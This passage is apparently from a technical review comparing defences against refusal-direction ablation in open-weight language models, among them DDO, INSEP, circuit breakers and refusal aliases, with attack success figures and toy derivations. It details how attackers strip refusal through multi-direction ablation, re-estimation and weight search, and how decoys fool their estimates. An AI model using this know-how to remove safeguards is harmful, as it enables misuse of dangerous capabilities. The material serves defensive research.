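| GLM-4-9B | 87.0 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 102 |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 65 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.5 | 1.3 | 65.0 | 35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7 | 10.7 | 77.6 | 25 |

The defence made little difference on Gemma-2 and Qwen3. Scores above 100% mean that the model answered fewer harmful requests after ablation than before. The Yi version answered half of them when nobody attacked it and none after the evaluators removed its refusal direction. One plausible reason is that ablation stops the model from refusing, so it begins the harmful answers that circuit breakers are meant to disrupt, and judges count the disrupted output as harmless. Attackers have no reason to ablate this model, despite its resistance score of 201%, because they can misuse it just by asking. Evaluators therefore need to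 count the plain request as one of the attacks.

Brugere and colleagues independently got equally uneven results when they retrained circuit breakers on eight models with the published default settings. After ablation, a classifier scored the models' harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.797 with the defence and 0.801 without it. Mistral-7B scored only 0.011 with the defence, but more than a third of its responses were incoherent.

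Both groups were promoting their own defences, and tuning matters a good deal. When Brugere and colleagues trained 100 versions with different settings on Qwen2.5-7B, their overall score for circuit breakers, which combines low harm with coherent answers and retained knowledge, rose from 0.459 to 0.763. The near-undefended results therefore show that the method doesn't transfer by default, but leave open whether it can work on those models.

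Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026), in *SOM Directions Are Better than One*, attacked circuit breakers by removing several directions together. They used a self-organising map, which represents the activations on harmful prompts by several points instead of one average. Subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from each point gives a candidate direction. This is similar to sorting the prompts by kind in the three-direction example, but nobody has to name the kinds. They then searched for the combination of directions whose removal eliminates the most refusals.

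On a Mistral-7B with circuit breakers, the attack succeeded 5.0% of the time when it removed one direction and 25.8% when it removed five. The model had answered no harmful requests before ablation, so its resistance was 95% with one direction removed and 74% with five. Brugere and colleagues write that this attack "breaks" the defence, which overstates the result, since the attack still failed on about three quarters of harmful requests. Removing seven directions instead of five lowered attack success to 18.3%. Piras and colleagues note that the number of possible combinations of directions grows quickly, which makes good ones harder to find.

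### How many directions refusal occupies

Whether a defence can spread refusal depends partly on how concentrated it was to begin with. Arditi and colleagues described refusal as depending on a single direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, dispute that. Instead of averaging activations, they used optimisation to search for directions that control refusal, and they looked for whole regions of them, which they call concept cones. A cone starts from a few basis vectors b₁, b₂, …, bₖ at right angles to one another and contains every combination

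λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ, with no λ below zero.

A cone of directions is a refusal cone if every direction in it controls refusal. To test this, the researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone and measured attack success after ablating each one. They found refusal cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

Refusal that spans a five-dimensional cone may be no harder to remove than refusal in a single direction. If ablating any one direction in the cone suppresses refusal, the attacker has more directions to choose from and needs to ablate only one. *Fool's Gold (2026)*, a paper on a different kind of defence, instead describes refusal in several directions as harder to remove.

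Simple addition can produce this behaviour. Suppose harmful prompts have activations (4, 4), harmless ones have (0, 0), and a later layer triggers refusal when the two numbers sum to at least 5. Removing either number from a harmful prompt leaves 4, so the model complies. Adding 6 to either number of a harmless prompt makes the model refuse. Both directions control refusal, but on harmful prompts neither is enough without the other. In the model that distinguished weapons, fraud and hacking, by contrast, any one number was enough to trigger refusal.

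Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, also found several directions but drew a different conclusion. They collected prompts for 11 kinds of refusal, including hate speech, help with crimes, requests that lack necessary information and requests for things the model can't do. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they computed a difference-in-means direction for each kind. On Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between pairs of directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), and several pairs were nearly at right angles.

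Adding any of these directions to the activations had almost the same effect. As the researchers increased the strength, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together until the model refused nearly everything. The style of the refusals depended on the direction. One direction made the model stress that it isn't human, another made it sound confused, and others brought out moral judgements or warnings about the law. Joad and colleagues compare the directions to a single control knob. They explain the pattern with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The 11 kinds of refusal shared a core of features, and each added some of its own.

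The researchers also removed the directions, which is a more relevant test for a defence. Directions from a single category reversed at most 14% of refusals in Gemma-2-9B and 39% in Llama-3-8B, though one reversed 74% in Qwen-7B. A direction averaged over prompts from all 11 categories reversed 81%, 70% and 87% respectively. Such an average achieves nothing in the weapons, fraud and hacking example, but here it worked better than any single-category direction. The different kinds of refusal must therefore have a large component in common, and one well-chosen direction captures much of it.

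The single-category figures are less reliable. The researchers also write that removing the general safety direction made refusals collapse in most safety categories. That claim is hard to reconcile with a table in which removing the same direction reverses between 2% and 14% of refusals overall.

The best evidence that attackers need to remove several directions comes from Piras and colleagues, whose method beat single-direction ablation on all seven undefended models they tested. On Llama-3-8B, attack success rose from 15.1% to 88.1%. But Muhamed and colleagues got 85.1% on that model by removing one direction per layer, so the 15.1% probably reflects a poor estimate of the direction. On Gemma-2-9B, attack success rose from 38.9% to 96.3%, but Wollschläger and colleagues reached 91.8% with one direction found by optimisation. Only Llama-2-7B clearly seemed to need several directions, since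 no single direction got above 1.3% and seven together reached 59.1%.

Piras and colleagues found that ablating several directions with the self-organising map was more effective than ablating one on Qwen2.5-7B, with attack success of 96.0% against 78.0%. An independent comparison by Brugere and colleagues found the opposite on the same undefended model, measuring a harm score of 0.197 after ablating several directions with the map and 0.801 after ablating one.

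Refusal shows up along several directions, but this has given most undefended models little protection. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* similarly argues that a multi-dimensional representation of refusal doesn't establish that an attacker has to remove several dimensions.

### Redundancy, self-repair and depth

A model may keep refusing after an evaluator removes a well-estimated direction because it already had a redundant signal that is enough to cause refusal. Alternatively, later layers may compensate for the loss, as researchers sometimes find when they remove parts of language models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* offers this self-repair as a rival explanation for high resistance but does not measure it. Joad and colleagues also cite work by Nirmalendu Prakash and others on "hydra" features, which are refusal features that stay dormant until something suppresses earlier ones.

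Directional ablation acts on every layer, so later layers can't restore the removed direction, but self-repair is still possible because they can write a refusal signal along another one. Several studies have found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so an ablated model may still detect that a request is harmful and use that to rebuild the refusal.

Suppose every harmful prompt starts at (6, 0, 0), and a later layer writes a 6 into the second number only when the first is missing. An evaluator who studies the intact model sees one direction. After ablation, all harmful prompts move to (0, 6, 0), the model refuses, and resistance is 100%. Averaging again reveals the new direction because all harmful prompts share it. In the weapons, fraud and hacking model, by contrast, the surviving signals were present from the start, and sorting the prompts revealed them.

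An evaluator can distinguish redundancy from self-repair by finding the direction along which refusal survives ablation and examining it in the intact model. The model was redundant if harmful prompts already stood out along that direction, and it repaired itself if they stand out only after ablation. The success of repeated re-estimation against circuit breakers fits either explanation, because the attack recomputes the direction with all earlier ablations in place and would find the signal whether it was rebuilt or had been there before. Muhamed and colleagues did not investigate which explanation was correct.

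Redundancy would be real depth if each remaining signal could cause refusal alone and the signals depended on cues different enough that finding one did not expose the rest. Even then, an attacker could remove them one after another, and when an attack takes minutes, removing a few more directions adds little time. The protection lasts only if removing all the signals also destroys abilities the attacker wants to keep.

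Extended refusal offers a hint of this. Candidate directions that removed more refusals also tended to lower MMLU scores and make the text less fluent. On Llama-2-7B, ablation lowered the retrained model's MMLU score by 4.6 points and the original's by 0.7, but on Qwen2.5-3B the retrained model lost less than the original. A badly chosen direction can also damage a model without reducing its refusals, so the loss on Llama-2-7B could mean that refusal is entangled with the model's knowledge, or only that the ablation damaged the knowledge without removing the refusal.

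## Misleading the attacker's estimate with decoy signals

In the toy model from the first section, an evaluator who removed the wrong direction measured an ablation resistance of 100%, although refusal was as shallow as before. A developer can cause the same mistake deliberately by adding a second signal that differs strongly between harmful and harmless prompts. The difference in means then points mostly at this decoy, so ablation targets the decoy instead of refusal.

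Muhamed and colleagues built a defence on this idea in September 2026, called Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO). On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it cut attack success under standard ablation from 85.1% to 1.8%. The defended model answers 0.4% of harmful requests before ablation, so its ablation resistance is 99%, compared with 15% for the undefended model. DDO changes one neuron in each of nine layers and leaves every other weight alone, so the mechanism that produces refusals is essentially unchanged.

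### How the decoy gets into the estimate

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons. A neuron takes a reading from the residual stream and adds a vector back to it, with a size that depends on the reading. DDO takes over neurons that contribute little to the model's output. Each of them now reads the component along the refusal direction, a = r·x, and writes along a new direction u at right angles to r. The amount it writes is

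s · βa² · σ(βa)

Here s and β are positive numbers that set the strength. The function σ is close to 0 for strongly negative inputs and close to 1 for large positive ones. On harmful prompts a is large, so the decoy grows roughly with the square of the refusal signal. On harmless prompts a is usually small or negative, so the neuron adds almost nothing.

Suppose that in the three-number model every harmful prompt has activations (4, 3, 1) and every harmless one (1, −1, 1). With r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the component along r, a, is 4.8 for harmful prompts and −0.2 for harmless ones. A decoy neuron adds a² to the third number whenever a is positive, so the third number rises from 1 to about 24 for harmful prompts and stays at 1 for harmless ones. The difference in means changes from (3, 4, 0) to about (3, 4, 23), and the attacker's estimate becomes roughly (0.13, 0.17, 0.98), which points almost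 entirely along the third number. That number plays no part in refusal.

A short training run sets the directions in which the neurons write. At each step, the program computes the difference in means on the current model, ablates it, and penalises any change in the model's output, so the developers are optimising the model directly against a simulation of the test. Other terms in the training objective keep the model refusing harmful requests and keep its answers to harmless ones unchanged. A run takes about two minutes on one graphics processor, while the trained defences in the same comparison took between one and 15 hours. However, Muhamed and colleagues also tried 30 configurations of DDO per model before choosing one.

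Like DDO, ReFAT simulates ablation during training, but it trains the model to find another way to refuse, while DDO trains the neurons to spoil the attacker's estimate. Removing this part of DDO's objective raised the attack success rate from 1.8% to 43.2%. The rate was 72.3% with random decoy directions and no training, so a signal at right angles to refusal is not enough by itself.

In early versions, the model sometimes began a reply with "Sure" and switched to a refusal mid-sentence, which satisfied the training objective without producing a normal refusal. The researchers added a term that favours refusing from the first word. Without this term, the attack success rate was 41.8%.

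### Why a proportional decoy fails

A simpler decoy would add a signal in fixed proportion to the refusal signal. A short calculation shows why this cannot work. Let d be the difference in means scaled to length one. Ablation multiplies every activation by I − dd′, where I leaves a vector unchanged and dd′ picks out its component along d. Applied to d itself, this gives

(I − dd′)d = d − d(d′d) = 0

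because d′d = 1. At the point where the attacker measured the difference, harmful and harmless prompts therefore have the same average after ablation. This holds in every direction, including the true refusal direction.

In the toy model, let the decoy neuron add five times a to the third number. Harmful prompts move to (4, 3, 25) and harmless ones to (1, −1, 0), so the attacker's estimate is the difference, (3, 4, 25). Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction r is only 0.2. Ablating the estimate still moves both kinds of prompt to about (1, −1, 0), where the component along r is −0.2, and the model stops refusing. Harmful prompts have such a large component along the estimate that removing it also removes the entire refusal signal, even though the estimate tilts only slightly towards r.

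Muhamed and colleagues tested a linear decoy of this type on Llama-3-8B. Ablation succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 80% on the undefended model. It succeeded 68% of the time when they instead rotated refusal into a different direction, and 86% when they mapped harmful activations to random targets. An attacker who estimates the refusal direction on the defended model can still find it after a fixed linear change has moved it.

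The calculation also applies to the squared decoy. If the attacker removed the exact difference at a single layer, the averages would coincide there too. But standard ablation acts on all layers at once, using directions measured beforehand on the intact model. Suppose ablation in an early layer lowers a to −0.2 before the decoy neuron reads it, so the neuron adds nothing. If a later layer detects the harmful request by other means and writes the refusal signal again, the activations are (4, 3, 1), with no decoy. Removing the direction estimated on the intact model, (0.13, 0.17, 0.98), lowers the component along r only from 4.8 to 4.4, and the model refuses.

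A proportional decoy built into every write would have reappeared with the refusal signal, and the old estimate would have removed both. The researchers explain more generally that a response that varies with the prompt biases the estimate, and they don't trace this sequence in a real model. If the sequence is roughly right, an attacker who measures again with the earlier ablations in place should find the refusal signal without its decoy.

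### What the overlap bound guarantees

Muhamed and colleagues also prove a limit on how closely the attacker's directions can match refusal. The attacker collects the differences between harmful and harmless activations in a matrix and removes its k strongest directions. The overlap between these and the directions that cause refusal runs from 0, for right angles, to 1, when they share a direction. If the decoys are at right angles to everything that causes refusal, then

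overlap ≤ ρ_R / (σ_k − ρ)

provided that σ_k is greater than ρ. Here σ_k is the strength of the k-th strongest decoy pattern, ρ is the size of everything else in the matrix, and ρ_R is the part of that remainder that belongs to refusal. A strong decoy makes the denominator large and the permitted overlap small.

Strength is limited, because a decoy that is too large would disturb the model. If B is the total decoy strength, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared σ's, then the first k patterns satisfy kσ_k² ≤ B², which gives

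σ_k ≤ B / √k

The best protection against the removal of k directions comes from dividing the strength equally among k patterns, each of which is then weaker. Take B = 20, ρ = 2 and ρ_R = 1.5:

| Directions removed (k) | Greatest possible σ_k | Bound on overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.5 / 18 = 0.083 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.5 / 8 = 0.19 |
| 16 | 5 | 1.5 / 3 = 0.5 |

When k is 33 or more, the bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. The developer also has to choose the division before knowing the attack. A developer who prepared for four directions has σ₁ = 10 instead of 20, so the bound against an ordinary single-direction attack more than doubles, to 0.19.

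Low overlap doesn't guarantee that refusal survives. The proportional decoy in the toy model has σ₁ = 25 and ρ = ρ_R = 5, so the theorem limits the overlap to 0.25. The actual overlap is 0.2, but ablation still removes all of the refusal signal. To draw conclusions about behaviour from the overlap, the researchers have to assume that compliance rises at most in proportion to it, and the toy model violates that assumption. They also note that the bound applies to one fixed matrix. Re-estimation produces a new matrix each round, so for that attack they treat the bound as a diagnostic.

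Measurements on Llama-3-8B only partly fit the trade-off. When four decoy neurons per layer all took the same reading, the strongest pattern was 145 times as strong as the second. When each took a slightly different reading, the ratio fell to 15, and the strength of the strongest pattern fell from 339 to 83. In that series of models, increasing the number of neurons per layer from one to four raised attack success from 10% to 27% when the attacker removed one direction, but lowered it from 5% to 2% when the attacker removed 16.

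A separate test of DDO with a single reading gave 4% for one direction, 39% for 16 and 79% for 32, about the level of the undefended model. The two experiments used different set-ups, so the difference between their results does not isolate the benefit of varied readings. But the gap between 5% and 39% for nominally similar defences is much larger than the three-point improvement in the first series, so that improvement is weak evidence.

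### Stronger attacks, and the comparison with RepBend

The Llama-3 figures that Muhamed and colleagues highlight come from two versions of DDO. The version with one reading reached 1.8% under standard ablation and 18% under the automated weight search. For repeated re-estimation, they used a version with eight groups of neurons and slightly different readings.

RepBend, which extends circuit breakers with further training terms, is the most instructive trained defence to compare it with. The table gives attack success rates as percentages. The re-estimation column uses one judge's scores, and the other two columns average the scores of three judges.

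| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Standard ablation | Automated weight search | Re-estimation, worst round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.1 | 88.7 | 73 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 | 58 |
| DDO, one reading | 1.8 | 18.0 | not reported |
| DDO, eight readings | 0.1 | 22.7 | 65 |
| DDO, eight readings, tuned separately | 0.6 | 19.3 | 75 |

A developer who looked only at standard ablation would choose DDO over RepBend, even though RepBend lets through far fewer harmful answers under the weight search. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that long training spreads refusal across many weights, while a small edit is easier for a search to work around. That would be a real difference in depth, but they offer it as a plausible explanation and don't test it.

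DDO still did much better under the weight search than ReFAT, which had a similar score on standard ablation. The search changes the weights directly and doesn't rely on one fixed estimate, so DDO's 18% is some evidence of real resistance. For the two versions with eight readings, the search also considerably changed the model's output on harmless prompts, so an attacker might not want the resulting models.

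Re-estimation tests a decoy more directly, and by this test the decoy adds little protection. Attack success against the version with eight readings was 0% in the first round, 10% in the second and 65% in the fifth, compared with 73% in the first round against the undefended model. A round takes about two minutes, so the attacker needs about ten minutes instead of two. The defended model's MT-Bench score for conversation also fell from 7.67 to 6.17 by the fifth round, while the undefended model scored 7.47 after one round.

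The separately tuned version reached 75% attack success, slightly more than the undefended model, but only in the eighth round, when its conversation score had fallen to 2.95. In the seventh round, attack success was 66% and the score was 5.27. RepBend's worst round left a more usable model, with 58% attack success and a score of 6.62.

Conversation scores also help to interpret the low figures for standard ablation. The RepBend model scored 4.00 after one round of ablation, so some of its apparent refusals may actually be poor-quality text. The DDO model with eight readings scored 7.96, so its refusals are more likely to be real.

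The results on Mistral-7B are less clear. DDO reduced attack success to 5.7% before ablation and 0.0% after. But without any attack, the share of harmful requests that the model answered with a recognisable refusal phrase also fell, from 58% to 18%. Most of its responses to harmful requests are therefore probably neither standard refusals nor harmful answers. They could be refusals worded differently, evasions or nonsense.

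Muhamed and colleagues tested the decoy for other weaknesses. Attack success stayed between 6% and 12% even when the attacker had up to 1,024 prompts of each kind, eight times as many as the defence had used, so too little data doesn't explain the wrong estimate. Attempts to find the added neurons and switch them off only partly restored the attack's effect, with at most 17% success. DDO also helped against jailbreak prompts that its training had not included, cutting GCG's success rate from 27.7% to 1.7% and PAIR's from 55.1% to 37.5%. The method seems to do more than spoil the estimate, though why it helps against GCG is still a guess.

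To their credit, the researchers ran the attacks that hurt their own defence, though only on Llama-3. DDO also kept attack success below 10% on twelve other models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, but the only ablation test on those models was the standard one, which the training had simulated.

### Aliases and paired corrections

Two other groups hide the refusal signal and repair the damage this would do to the model. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) edits the weights that write the refusal signal so that they write a random vector, an alias, in its place. Later layers would not recognise the alias, so the method also corrects the weights that read from the residual stream. It needs no fine-tuning.

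Truong reports refusal scores (higher means more refusal) instead of percentages, so ablation resistance cannot be calculated. On Llama-3-8B, the score after ablation rose from 5.69 to 7.85, compared with about 10 before ablation. On Gemma-2-9B, it rose from −16.0 to −1.3, still well below the original score of 7.1, and the share of school mathematics problems the model solved fell from 56.2% to 33.6%. Truong tested one attack and acknowledges that aliases make refusal harder to locate without strengthening it.

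*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) makes the activations an attacker measures differ from those the model uses. A small addition to one layer distorts the activations there, mainly by counteracting the refusal signal, and is trained to make harmful and harmless prompts hard to tell apart. An addition to the next layer is trained to undo the distortion for the rest of the model, and it restores the activations to nearly their original values. Refusal downstream is therefore designed to be the same as in the original model.

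The evaluation used the automated weight search on four Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. The researchers limited how far an edit could shift the model's output on harmless prompts and recorded the lowest refusal rate the search could reach. The defence raised this rate from 16.25% to 71.75% on average. When they allowed much larger shifts, the defended models' refusal rate still averaged at least 54%, against 3.75% for the originals. Under a tighter limit, however, the search lowered the refusal rate to only 97% on the original Qwen3-4B but to 78% on the defended version, so the defence helped an attacker working under that limit.

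These results are better than most defences achieve against a weight search, but the search relies on the ordinary difference in means, which the defence is designed to distort. *Bait-and-Recover* reports no test with another way of estimating the direction, so the 71.75% applies only to this method. It also claims no protection against fine-tuning.

### Letting refusal go and falsifying the answers

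*Fool's Gold* assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing refusal. Its defence trains the model to give fluent answers with at least one critical error once refusal has been removed. The model learns these false answers under a simulated ablation during training. Separate training terms keep the released model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones as usual.

In an experiment on Qwen3-14B, training made a behaviour depend almost entirely on whether the model had been attacked. The model learned to produce a harmless marker phrase in response to certain prompts. After training under simulated ablation, it produced the phrase in 0.55% of responses before a real attack and 99.98% after. In a version with ordinary training, the rate fell from 78.31% to 0.14%.

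The main evaluation tested eight models on chemical and biological hazards, and seven met criteria fixed in advance. In those seven, a judge found a fatal flaw in 51 to 90% of the answers after a fresh attack, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in attacked models without the defence.

Ablation resistance does not measure any of this. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request before ablation and answers 85% of them after, and 70% of those answers contain a fatal error. An evaluator who counts every answer gets a resistance of 15%, the same as for undefended Llama-3, while one who counts only answers without a fatal error gets about 75%. Circuit breakers raise a milder form of the same problem, since they disrupt the harmful answer instead of protecting refusal. In Truong's test on Llama-3-8B they scored no better than no defence, although Muhamed and colleagues found almost no harmful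 answers from a Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers under standard ablation.

The higher figure has problems too. An answer with no detected fatal error may still be wrong, and an attacker can ask the same question many times and compare the answers. With 64 samples per question, this method recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the prompts on Qwen3-14B, and for considerably more on some other models. The rate on Qwen3-14B was 41.7% for an attacker who could check proposed details but not supply them. A false procedure can also endanger whoever follows it and people nearby, and the paper acknowledges that safe deployment would need closer supervision of the decoys' content.

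### Is raising the cost enough?

Defenders can reply that depth was never the aim. Muhamed and colleagues describe DDO as a layer that makes attacks harder, and they offer no complete guarantee. Many people who remove refusals run a public tool with its default settings and know little about how it works. According to its documentation, the popular tool that Bait-and-Recover was tested against had produced more than 3,000 community models by May 2026. If a two-minute edit makes such tools fail, some of those people will give up, and a developer loses little by applying the edit.

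This is a reasonable case for using decoys, but its strength depends on who removes the refusals. One patient person can defeat the defence and upload the result for everyone else to download. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that users already have this option. Their re-estimation attack is also fully automatic, so a toolmaker could build the extra rounds into the next version.

The protection also works only if the original weights stay private. Truong intends aliases to be added before a model's first release, because anyone with the unprotected weights can ablate those. DDO and Fool's Gold rely on the same assumption. Muhamed and colleagues nevertheless suggest that hosting sites could apply DDO to models before redistributing them. This would not protect a model whose original is already public, such as the Llama-3 version in their experiments, because an attacker could download the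 original instead.

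## Removing the difference that the attack looks for

INSEP, a defence by Brugere and colleagues, trains the model to bring its activations on harmful and harmless prompts together until the difference in their means is of little use to an attacker, and to keep refusing harmful prompts throughout. This shrinks the difference, whereas a decoy hides it behind a larger one.

### Measuring and reducing separability

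At each layer, INSEP takes the component along the current refusal direction, p = r·x, at the last token of every prompt. It then calculates

separability = (m_H − m_S)² / (v_H + v_S)

Here m_H and v_H are the mean and variance of p on harmful prompts, and m_S and v_S are the mean and variance on harmless ones. If p averages 4.8 on harmful prompts and −0.2 on harmless ones, with a variance of 1 for each, separability is 5² / 2 = 12.5. Training can lower this to 0.125 by reducing the gap between the means from 5 to 0.5, or by keeping the gap at 5 and raising both variances to 100. Shrinking all the activations wouldn't help, because the numerator and denominator would fall by the same factor. In Llama-3.2-1B, training reduced the gap from 2.13 to 0.09 and raised the standard deviation from 0.39 to 1.33 at the layer the researchers examined.

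If training merged only typical prompts, an attacker could still estimate the direction from unusual ones. INSEP therefore looks for the prompts that are still furthest apart:

1. Draw 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts at random and run the current model on them.
2. Rescale the activations so that they vary equally in all directions (this is called whitening), and find the axis along which the harmful prompts lie furthest from the harmless average.
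3. Choose the 64 prompts of each kind that this axis separates best.
4. Recompute the difference in means on the chosen prompts and adjust the weights to lower separability in the layer where it is highest.

Once the prompts are sorted along the axis, the best subset in step 3 is always an unbroken run, so the program only compares 65 × 65 = 4,225 pairs of runs. An exhaustive search would consider about 10³⁷ subsets of each kind.

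Three further terms in the training objective preserve behaviour by training the model to reproduce the original model's refusals of harmful prompts, to reproduce its answers to harmless ones, and to refuse even when an attacker has supplied a compliant opening. When the researchers dropped the training on harmless answers, Qwen2.5-7B produced even less harm under ablation than with the full method (0.030 against 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1), but only 59% of its responses were coherent.

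### What is left when the averages coincide

Suppose one number in a toy model is 0.9 or 1.1 on harmless prompts and 3 or −1 on harmful ones, with the two values equally likely in each case, and nothing else differs. The number averages 1 on both kinds of prompt, so the difference in means is zero and the attacker has no direction to remove. A finite sample would give a small random difference, but removing a random direction rarely affects refusal. The number's spread still differs between the two kinds of prompt, so the model can still refuse if a later layer responds to how far the number is from 1.

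*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this for concept erasure, which removes a chosen piece of information, such as a person's gender, from activations. Two groups have the same average activation if and only if no linear classifier can do better than giving every example the same score, on any standard (convex) measure of error. The information may still survive in a nonlinear form. In the toy model, for example, squaring the distance from 1 identifies every harmful prompt.

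Directional ablation is a simple form of concept erasure, since it makes the averages equal at the layer where the attacker measured them. Applying erasure to a finished model would remove its refusals, as ablation does, because later layers depend on the erased difference. INSEP gradually brings the averages together while training the model to refuse, so refusal comes to depend on something else.

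In practice the averages become close but not equal. Across the late layers of Llama-3.2-1B, the difference in means shrank to about a tenth of its original length. Its small size alone does not protect the model, because ablation rescales the direction to length one. Directions estimated from separate sets of prompts still had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, compared with 0.99 before training, so the attacker's estimate was less stable but far from random. The model kept refusing after the researchers removed this direction, which suggests that refusal had come to depend on something else.

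Brugere and colleagues also checked whether harmful and harmless prompts were still distinguishable. They used AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.488 along the estimated refusal direction, but was still 0.999 along a direction computed from whitened activations. Both results are possible because a gap of 0.1 in a number that otherwise varies by only 0.01 separates the prompts almost perfectly, yet barely affects the difference in means.

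An attacker could remove the whitened direction instead. On the undefended model, this gave a harm score of 0.395, compared with 0.540 for removing the ordinary refusal direction, even though the whitened direction separated the prompts slightly better. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) makes a related distinction between how well one direction summarises refusal and how much removing it changes behaviour. On the INSEP model, removing the whitened direction gave a harm score of 0.036, about the same as removing the ordinary one.

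The researchers conclude that the remaining difference reflects what the prompts are about, not the decision to refuse, because the same direction already separates the prompts at the original model's first layer. But the two may be linked. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), adding the direction for harmfulness made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless instructions, though the effect was much weaker in Qwen2 and Llama 2. If harmfulness triggers refusal in an INSEP model too, a better attack could target that direction. Luke Bailey and others have also shown that activations can be reshaped to mislead classifiers that read them without changing the model's behavior.

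An AUC near 0.5 can also hide differences within subgroups, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. They applied concept erasure to photographs of faces and, in all four image models they tested, could still detect the erased attribute among pictures that shared another label. Similarly, if weapons prompts scored above harmless ones along the refusal direction and fraud prompts scored below, the overall AUC could be 0.5 even though both kinds were easy to tell from harmless ones. This may be why removing several local directions with a self-organising map was the strongest attack on INSEP in four of the eight models in the main comparison.

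### Seven defences on eight models

That comparison covers models with 1 to 14 billion parameters from six families. Besides INSEP, it includes ReFAT, LAT, circuit breakers, refusal aliases, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART, another method that trains refusal to survive ablation) and Booster, a defence against harmful fine-tuning. The researchers trained each defence three times on each model and repeated three of the five attacks with three samples of prompts each time. These repeats reduce the influence of a lucky training run or a lucky estimate of the direction on the result.

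The table gives harm scores for Qwen2.5-7B. Affine editing removes the refusal direction and adds a constant offset.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard ablation | Affine editing | Several directions | Automated weight search | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.801 | 0.576 | 0.197 | 0.847 | 0.101 |
| INSEP | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.076 | 0.171 | 0.022 |
| ART | 0.160 | 0.374 | 0.321 | 0.598 | 0.302 |
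| Booster | 0.432 | 0.171 | 0.335 | 0.770 | 0.200 |
| LAT | 0.608 | 0.109 | 0.192 | 0.862 | 0.002 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.797 | 0.582 | 0.198 | 0.909 | 0.098 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.041 | 0.046 | 0.064 | 0.048 | 0.117 |
| ReFAT | 0.734 | 0.769 | 0.604 | 0.847 | 0.528 |

If harm before any attack were close to zero, INSEP would raise ablation resistance from about 20% to about 95%. Refusal aliases did better than INSEP under four of the five attacks, but only 54% of that model's responses were coherent.

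INSEP was less effective on Mistral-7B, where it reduced harm under standard ablation from 0.720 to 0.318. The model still gave coherent responses and rarely refused harmless requests.

In these tests, ReFAT barely helped against ablation and made prefilling five times as harmful. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier results on Llama-3-8B, where ReFAT withstood standard ablation. Brugere and colleagues rebuilt ReFAT, ART and refusal aliases from the papers describing them because no public code was available. ReFAT's poor scores could come from the method, the new implementation or the different base model.

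### Combining harm with usefulness

To avoid rewarding broken models, the researchers rank defences by a composite score:

composite = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU after defence / MMLU before)

Coherence is the share of responses that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that address the question. A separate language model judges both. Taking the lowest of the three behavioural measures means fluent writing can't make up for refusing everything.

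INSEP's average harm on Qwen2.5-7B is 0.075, its weakest behavioural measure is 0.936, and its MMLU score did not fall. Its composite is therefore 0.925 × 0.936 × 1, or about 0.87. An attacker would choose the best attack instead of an average one, so the researchers also calculate the composite from the highest harm. INSEP's highest harm is 0.171, which lowers its composite to 0.78. LAT's composite on the same model falls from 0.53 to 0.11, because the weight search produces a harm score of 0.862 while prefilling produces almost no harm.

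Averaged over the base models, the two methods give quite different rankings:

| Defence | Composite, average harm | Composite, worst harm |
|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| LAT | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| Undefended | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.378 | 0.326 |

Refusal aliases move from last place to third, and LAT drops from fourth to seventh. INSEP ranks first either way. On individual models, it loses only to the circuit-breaker version of Mistral-7B, which is often incoherent, and only when the score uses the worst harm.

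Every defence except INSEP had lower average harm than the undefended model on some base models, from two for ART and LAT to five for ReFAT. Some of these differences are trivial. Circuit breakers scored 0.459 on Qwen2.5-7B, against 0.470 with no defence, which probably means only that the defence had no effect. Other differences reflect real damage to the model, and a ranking by harm alone would have put two damaged models first. LAT reduced harm on Llama-3.2-1B to 0.003, the lowest of any defence on that model, but it refused 86% of harmless requests. Gemma-2-2B with refusal aliases had an average harm score of 0.007 but a directness of 0.170, so about five in six of its responses did not address the question.

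Evasive replies are a less obvious case. When a user asked for help with a provocative blog headline, the ART model replied that it didn't understand and asked for more detail. It gave similar replies to many harmful requests. To see whether it would comply if pressed, the researchers followed up on 163 such replies by telling the model to continue or repeating the request. It never produced a harmful answer, and in 159 cases it repeated the same non-answer word for word, which looks more like damage to the model than caution.

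### How much of the gain comes from merging the activations

The researchers also trained a version of INSEP on Qwen2.5-7B without the separability term and with prompts chosen at random, leaving only the training on refusals, harmless answers and supplied openings. The composite was still 0.692, higher than that of any rival defence at its default settings. Standard ablation produced a harm score of 0.430, compared with 0.801 for the undefended model and 0.052 for the full method, so about half of the protection comes from training that does not deliberately merge the activations.

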